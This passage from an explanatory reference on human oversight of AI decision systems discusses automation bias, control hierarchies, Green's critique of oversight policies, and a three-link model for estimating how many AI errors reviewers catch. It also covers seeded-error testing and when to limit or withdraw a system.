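2. Substitution, such as using a safer chemical
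3. Engineering controls, such as an extractor fan
4. Administrative controls, such as training and procedures
5. Personal protective equipment, such as gloves.

Hospitals use a similar list when they investigate accidents. CMPA's *Action Hierarchy Tool*, from a Canadian association that defends doctors in legal cases, classes double checks, warnings, new policies and training as weaker actions because they depend on people remembering to do the task correctly. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, advises at least one stronger or intermediate action for every root cause in its *guidelines for development of strong corrective actions*, and accepts weaker ones as a temporary measure until something better is ready. *Fall prevention through a systems approach* describes a recent course in England, completed by 483 patient-safety specialists, that encouraged them to use this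 ranking.

Some of the evidence on automation bias supports this order. Teaching professional aircrews about the bias had no detectable effect, and adding a second pilot at the same display brought no clear advantage. The top two items on the list are also easy to apply to AI. Elimination would mean not using AI for a decision, and substitution would mean using a system that makes fewer mistakes.

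The middle of the list doesn't apply well to automation bias. An extractor fan works whether or not the worker thinks about it, but a cognitive forcing function, though also part of the equipment, works only if the reviewer uses the pause to think. Drivers learned to dismiss the reminders built into Autopilot. Most of what an employer can do about staffing, authority and targets counts as an administrative control, which ranks as low as training. An employer that followed the ranking strictly would therefore buy a confidence display before it allowed reviewers to overrule the system.

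Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, make a related objection from hospitals. Four British clinical teams had searched their own work for hazards and planned 42 measures in response. The researchers classed 35 of these as administrative controls, six as engineering controls and one, a new standard pump for preventing blood clots, as substitution. If the ranking is right, these teams mostly chose badly. Liberati and colleagues suspect the ranking instead, for three reasons:

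- It puts measures of very different quality in one category. A lecture and a realistic group simulation both count as training.
- It ignores the fit between hazard and measure. If the hazard is that staff don't know a procedure, training may work better than new equipment.
- It leaves out whether managers and influential clinicians support a measure, which can decide whether anyone uses it.

The study didn't follow the 42 measures to see which ones reduced harm, so it can't show that the supposedly weak ones worked. The point about fit is still convincing, because reviewers can fail for different reasons. Liberati and colleagues accept that the ranking can help a team think of options. That seems the best use for it here, since a hospital whose first idea is always another training course should at least consider whether it could remove the hazard.

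### Mapping the causes and the conditions

A bow tie analysis shows how an accident could develop and what could stop it. According to the Health Economics Unit's *Bow tie analysis* (2024), a guide for healthcare staff, each diagram usually has one "top event", which occurs when people lose control of a hazard. Barriers can stop threats from causing this event, or stop the event from leading to its consequences. For an AI that reads mammograms, the event might be that a radiologist accepts a wrong all-clear. A heavy caseload would be a threat, and extra staff would be the barrier. A delayed diagnosis would be a consequence, which a later audit could still prevent.

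*Exploring the risks of automation bias in healthcare artificial intelligence applications* (Abdelwanis, Alarafati and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to AI that supports clinical decisions. It proposes preventive measures for the design phase and others to limit the harm after deployment. The second kind is useful because lists of remedies for automation bias often end with the reviewer's decision, but people may still need help after that, as sub-postmasters did once the Post Office had accepted a false figure. However, a manager can't tell from a diagram with ten barriers which one to strengthen first, and Abdelwanis and colleagues call for quantitative evaluation of the measures.

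Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, begin with the reviewer and ask what she needs to reduce risk. Their four conditions are a way to intervene, the relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions, which closely match the conditions in the EDPS's guidance. Self-control means that she can decide on an action and carry it out, and she may not be able to do so if she is exhausted or numbed by boredom.

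She is effective by their definition only if she meets all four conditions, although each is a matter of degree. For example, an expert with a broken stop button can't prevent anything. This is a good reason to look for a missing condition before improving one that is already adequate.

Sterz and colleagues also list sixteen factors in the system, the person and the environment, and mark which conditions each one affects. Training is the only factor they mark as helping with all four conditions. That isn't enough reason to start with training, because the marks show only the direction of an effect, and experiments on teaching people about automation bias suggest that the effect can be small. The paper's discussion of accountability is more useful for choosing a level. Having to justify her decisions may make a reviewer more attentive. But if she has to file a report only when she overrules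 the system, she may let an error stand because she can't explain her doubt well enough. An employer could reduce this problem by also asking for reasons for a random sample of approvals.

Intentions can depend on the job as well as the person. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) extends these four conditions with ideas from research on work design. Designers can make the work satisfying enough that reviewers are more likely to want to do it well, though they can't stop someone with bad intentions.

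### Justifying the system before relying on reviewers

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that institutions turn to reviewers too early. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and found that most of the research contradicts these documents' assumptions about what people can do. People who are free to overrule an algorithm often do so when it is right. Police in London believed that matches from a live facial-recognition system were correct three times as often as they were.

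His second criticism is that an agency can adopt a poor algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, then blame that person when something goes wrong. Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could surely have done better, but they hadn't chosen the system.

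Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it. They would also have to provide evidence that people can oversee it, from experiments with laypeople and then with the practitioners who would use it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the justification. He would ban some uses no matter how accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, he suggests dividing the work based on two questions.

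| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm is not trustworthy | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| The algorithm is trustworthy | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

He calls an algorithm "trustworthy" if it is transparent and has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, whether or not its users trust it. The standard is higher where mistakes do more damage.

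Green is right about who should have to provide the evidence. An agency that expects its staff to correct an algorithm has often, in effect, admitted that the algorithm isn't good enough, and he would have the agency improve it or stop using it. Green would leave decisions to people by default, but people also make mistakes, and a slow approval process prolongs them. He replies that an agency can reform its decisions without adopting the algorithm. Much of his evidence also comes from predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which a reviewer can't verify at the time. Reviewers may do better where they can see the error, as they could in the maze experiments. A private employer has no elected body to approve its plans, but it could still write the justification and run the tests.

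### A method based on three links

The method below combines parts of these guides. It is this reference's own synthesis, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Ask whether human review improves the decisions.
2. Estimate how often reviewers catch a wrong recommendation, and where they fail.
3. For each possible measure, estimate how many more errors they would catch and how many right recommendations they would wrongly overturn.
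4. Identify who can introduce each measure, then choose one and measure again.

To catch an error, a reviewer has to check the recommendation, detect that it is wrong and overrule it. The probability that she catches it is therefore

P(check) × P(detect if checked) × P(overrule if detected).

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, the closest precedent for the three links, lists five preconditions for oversight: the right information is available, the person notices it, she interprets it correctly, she is able to intervene, and an intervention is feasible in the circumstances. The three links are cruder, but an employer has a better chance of measuring them.

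Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations a month and 500 are wrong. Reviewers check 40% of the wrong ones, detect the error in half of those, and overrule the system in 90% of the cases where they detect one. They stop 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 18% of the errors, or 90, and let the other 410 through.

These figures help with the first step. Reviewers reduce the number of wrong decisions from 500 to 410, but they add an error each time they overturn a right recommendation. If they overturn more than 90 of the 9,500 right ones, just under 1%, they cause more errors than they prevent. This is a realistic worry, since human–AI combinations in the meta-analysis did worse on average than the better of the two alone. An employer may still need reviewers because the law requires them, applicants should be able to talk to a person, or the errors they catch are the most harmful ones. It should then judge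 the review by how well it serves that purpose.

#### Comparing the measures

The employer is considering two measures. Training would raise detection from 0.5 to 0.6. A flag on doubtful recommendations would raise the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers check from 0.4 to 0.6. The lower half of the table covers the case where managers penalize people for overruling the system, so reviewers overrule it for only 20% of the errors they detect.

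| | Check | Detect | Overrule | Errors caught, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 90 |
| With training | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 108 |
| With the flag | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 135 |
| With both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 162 |
| Overruling penalized | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Penalized, with training | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 24 |
| Penalized, with the flag | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 30 |
| Penalty removed | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 90 |

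Because the links multiply, a measure's effect depends on the proportion by which it raises its link. Training multiplies the number of errors caught by 1.2, and the flag multiplies it by 1.5. The weakest link can be raised by the largest proportion. If reviewers checked every wrong recommendation, they could catch up to 2.5 times as many errors, whereas perfect willingness to overrule would add only a ninth. But the weakest link isn't always the best one to work on, because the available measures may not improve it much. If training raised detection above 0.75, for example, it would help more than the flag.

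Where managers penalize overruling, the order changes completely. Reviewers then catch four more errors with training, ten more with the flag, and 70 more when the penalty is removed. The Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged changes may have been in this position. The employer, unlike the reviewers or the developer, can remove such a penalty, probably for less than the price of a new interface, if its managers are willing to give up some control.

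The flag could also make reviewers overcautious. If they overturn another 1% of the 9,500 right recommendations, they add 95 errors and catch only 45 more wrong recommendations, so total errors rise by 50. The total would stay the same if they overturned about another 0.5%. At 1%, the flag is worth having only if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than about twice as much harm as rejecting a right one. Step three therefore needs both error rates.

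### Finding the weak link

An employer seldom knows which recommendations are wrong, so it can't simply count the errors that reviewers catch. Airports avoid this problem by using Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images.

A seeded error applies the same idea to recommendations. The employer takes a past case whose correct answer it now knows, attaches a wrong recommendation, and mixes the case in with the reviewer's ordinary work. Unlike the airport screener, who has to find a threat in an image, the reviewer also has to resist a wrong recommendation. The software must block any decision on a seeded case before it affects anyone. Where that is hard to guarantee, as in a hospital's live records, the employer should run the test on a separate set of old cases.

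The share of seeded errors that reviewers catch estimates the product of the three links. To separate them, the employer needs other evidence.

| Weak link | Evidence | Possible measures | Who can introduce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | Logs show approvals without a look at the underlying documents | Fewer cases per shift; a flag on doubtful cases | Deployer; developer |
| Detect | Reviewers open the documents but miss the seeded error | Practice on past errors; expert reviewers; a display that puts the evidence beside each claim | Deployer; developer |
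| Overrule | Reviewers recognize the error in a confidential test but approve it at work | Clear authority; no penalty for overruling; an easy way to reject an output | Deployer; developer; regulator |

A log can show that somebody opened a document, but not that they read it. Interviews can reveal pressure from managers, but they are less reliable evidence of checking, because the recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment couldn't tell how far they had followed the AI. A comparison is more reliable for the last link, from noticing an error to overruling it. The employer can ask reviewers to mark errors in old cases, with no consequences for anyone, and see whether they mark many more than they overrule in their ordinary work.

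#### How many seeded errors an employer needs

If reviewers catch 18 of 100 seeded errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 27%. In the example, the flag raises the rate from 18% to 27%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the employer would need more than 300 seeded errors before the change and as many after it. About 80 each time would be enough to detect the much larger effect of removing the penalty. A small employer can therefore look for big problems but can't rank two similar measures, so it might as well choose the cheaper one.

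Adding 300 seeded errors to one month's 10,000 recommendations would raise the share of wrong ones from 5% to nearly 8%. That might make reviewers more alert than usual and the result too favourable, so it would be better to spread the errors over several months. They should also resemble the system's own errors, because reviewers who catch crude mistakes may still miss plausible ones.

Reviewers may also behave differently because they know about the test. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), a record of expert workshops, describes surgical students training with an AI system who were so afraid of having their mistakes recorded that they performed unnaturally. It also notes that rewarding people for having no accidents can lead them not to report accidents. An employer that punishes people for missing seeded errors could similarly teach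 them to reject anything unusual, including good recommendations. It would do better to tell reviewers that the tests exist, give them feedback, and use the combined results to judge the working conditions. IHI, an American organization that works to improve healthcare, likewise treats individual performance in accident investigations as a symptom of problems in the wider system.

### What the multiplication leaves out

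#### Links that affect one another

The formula is exact for a given month, but changing one link can change the others. Suppose the flag gets reviewers to check 100 more wrong recommendations, but these are harder than the ones already checked, so the reviewers detect only 30% of them. They would then catch 117 errors in total instead of 135. Something similar may have happened in the hiring experiment, where participants opened more pages after a warning but didn't choose significantly better applicants. A penalty for overruling can also weaken the first link, because a reviewer who expects to approve everything has little reason to check.

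A person who overrules a wrong recommendation may still make a wrong decision. For example, a doctor may reject the AI's wrong diagnosis and choose another wrong one. When there are more than two possible answers, the employer should therefore count correct final decisions as well as the AI errors that users catch.

#### Review time

At high volume, the links affect each other mainly through time. Suppose a proper check takes five minutes and reviewers check 40% of 10,000 monthly recommendations, which takes about 333 hours. If the employer orders them to check everything but hires no one, they have two minutes for each recommendation. If detection then falls from 0.5 to 0.2, they catch 1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of the errors, the same share as before, even though the logs would show full compliance.

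The employer can pay for more hours, send fewer cases to reviewers or make each check quicker. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, a technique that can help send fewer cases to reviewers. For each case, the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a probability fixed in advance. If the set has only one answer, the system decides. If it has several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, people who chose from such a set were more accurate. But reviewers don't see the errors in cases the system decides, so the employer still has to inspect a sample of those cases.

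Sending people only the difficult cases also changes their job. The National Academies' record describes a call centre that automated its easy calls. Employees lost the breaks those calls had given them and became more stressed and anxious. Reviewers who see only doubtful cases may need more time per case than they averaged when easy cases were included.

#### Unequal harms

The 500 errors are unlikely to be equally serious. If 50 of them each do 20 times as much harm as the others, they cause more than two thirds of the total harm. A measure that catches ten of them may prevent more harm than one that catches 100 minor errors. The employer should therefore seed serious errors as well as common ones and estimate the links for each group separately.

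#### Cost, delay and fading effects

A deployer can often start a course within weeks, but a developer may need a year to build and test a flag. In the example, training catches 18 more errors a month and the flag catches 45 more. If training starts immediately and the flag arrives after a year, training catches 324 more errors over the first 18 months and the flag catches 270. Over two years, the totals are 432 for training and 540 for the flag.

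This assumes that neither effect fades, which is optimistic. Drivers who had heard about the limits of Volvo's system became more distracted in their second fortnight. Reviewers may also stop noticing a flag that is often wrong. If training has to be repeated every few months, it costs more per error caught, and a measure that looked cheaper in a trial may end up more expensive. The only way to find out whether the effects last is to repeat the test with seeded errors some months later.

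### When to act before measuring

Some faults are obvious without an experiment. A reviewer with 200 cases that each need three minutes has ten hours of work, which won't fit in an eight-hour shift. Other obvious faults are that a reviewer can't reject an output, can't see the documents behind it or loses her bonus for disagreeing. Writing down who does what can reveal other gaps. *Keeping an Eye on AI* did this for a hiring system and found that two people shared the oversight and each might leave it to the other.

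Employers also shouldn't wait for measurements when the next error could kill someone. After the Patriot system shot down a second friendly aircraft, the Air Force took away the batteries' freedom to fire without waiting for a study. An employer can likewise restrict the system first and investigate afterwards. It should set a date for reconsidering the restriction, because an emergency rule may also block good decisions.

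Cheap, reversible measures need less evidence than expensive ones. A manager who learns that the system has been misreading one type of invoice should tell the reviewers right away. Such a warning is a weak action in the patient-safety ranking, but it is reasonable until the developer fixes the fault.

### When to limit or withdraw the system

Even with both training and the flag, reviewers in the example miss 338 of the 500 errors. Suppose the developer instead halves the number of errors to 250. Reviewers may check the better system less, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did, but even if they caught no errors, only 250 would get through. For errors that are frequent and similar, improving the system may be far more effective than anything the employer can do for its reviewers.

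If the developer can't improve the system enough, the employer can limit its use. A hospital could keep the system for the types of scan it has handled well and leave the rest to doctors. A lender could use it to approve loans but never to refuse them, if a wrongful refusal did much more harm than a bad loan. Green's two questions help here, because a system may be trustworthy for routine applications but unsuitable for those that need discretion.

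An employer should withdraw a system when the errors that still get through do more harm than the system prevents, and no affordable measure would change that. This judgment has to take into account how the work would otherwise get done. Withdrawing an AI that misses some cancers doesn't help patients if the doctors who replace it have no time and miss more. An employer should also withdraw a system, or at least pause it, if a single error could be disastrous and the employer can't find out how many get through.

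These limits are easier to set before deployment. An organization could decide, for example, to suspend a system if reviewers miss more than one in ten of the serious seeded errors, and name the person who will order the suspension. A year after deployment, managers may have cut the staff who used to do the work, and those who remain may be out of practice. To be able to switch the system off, the organization therefore has to keep enough people who can do the job without it.
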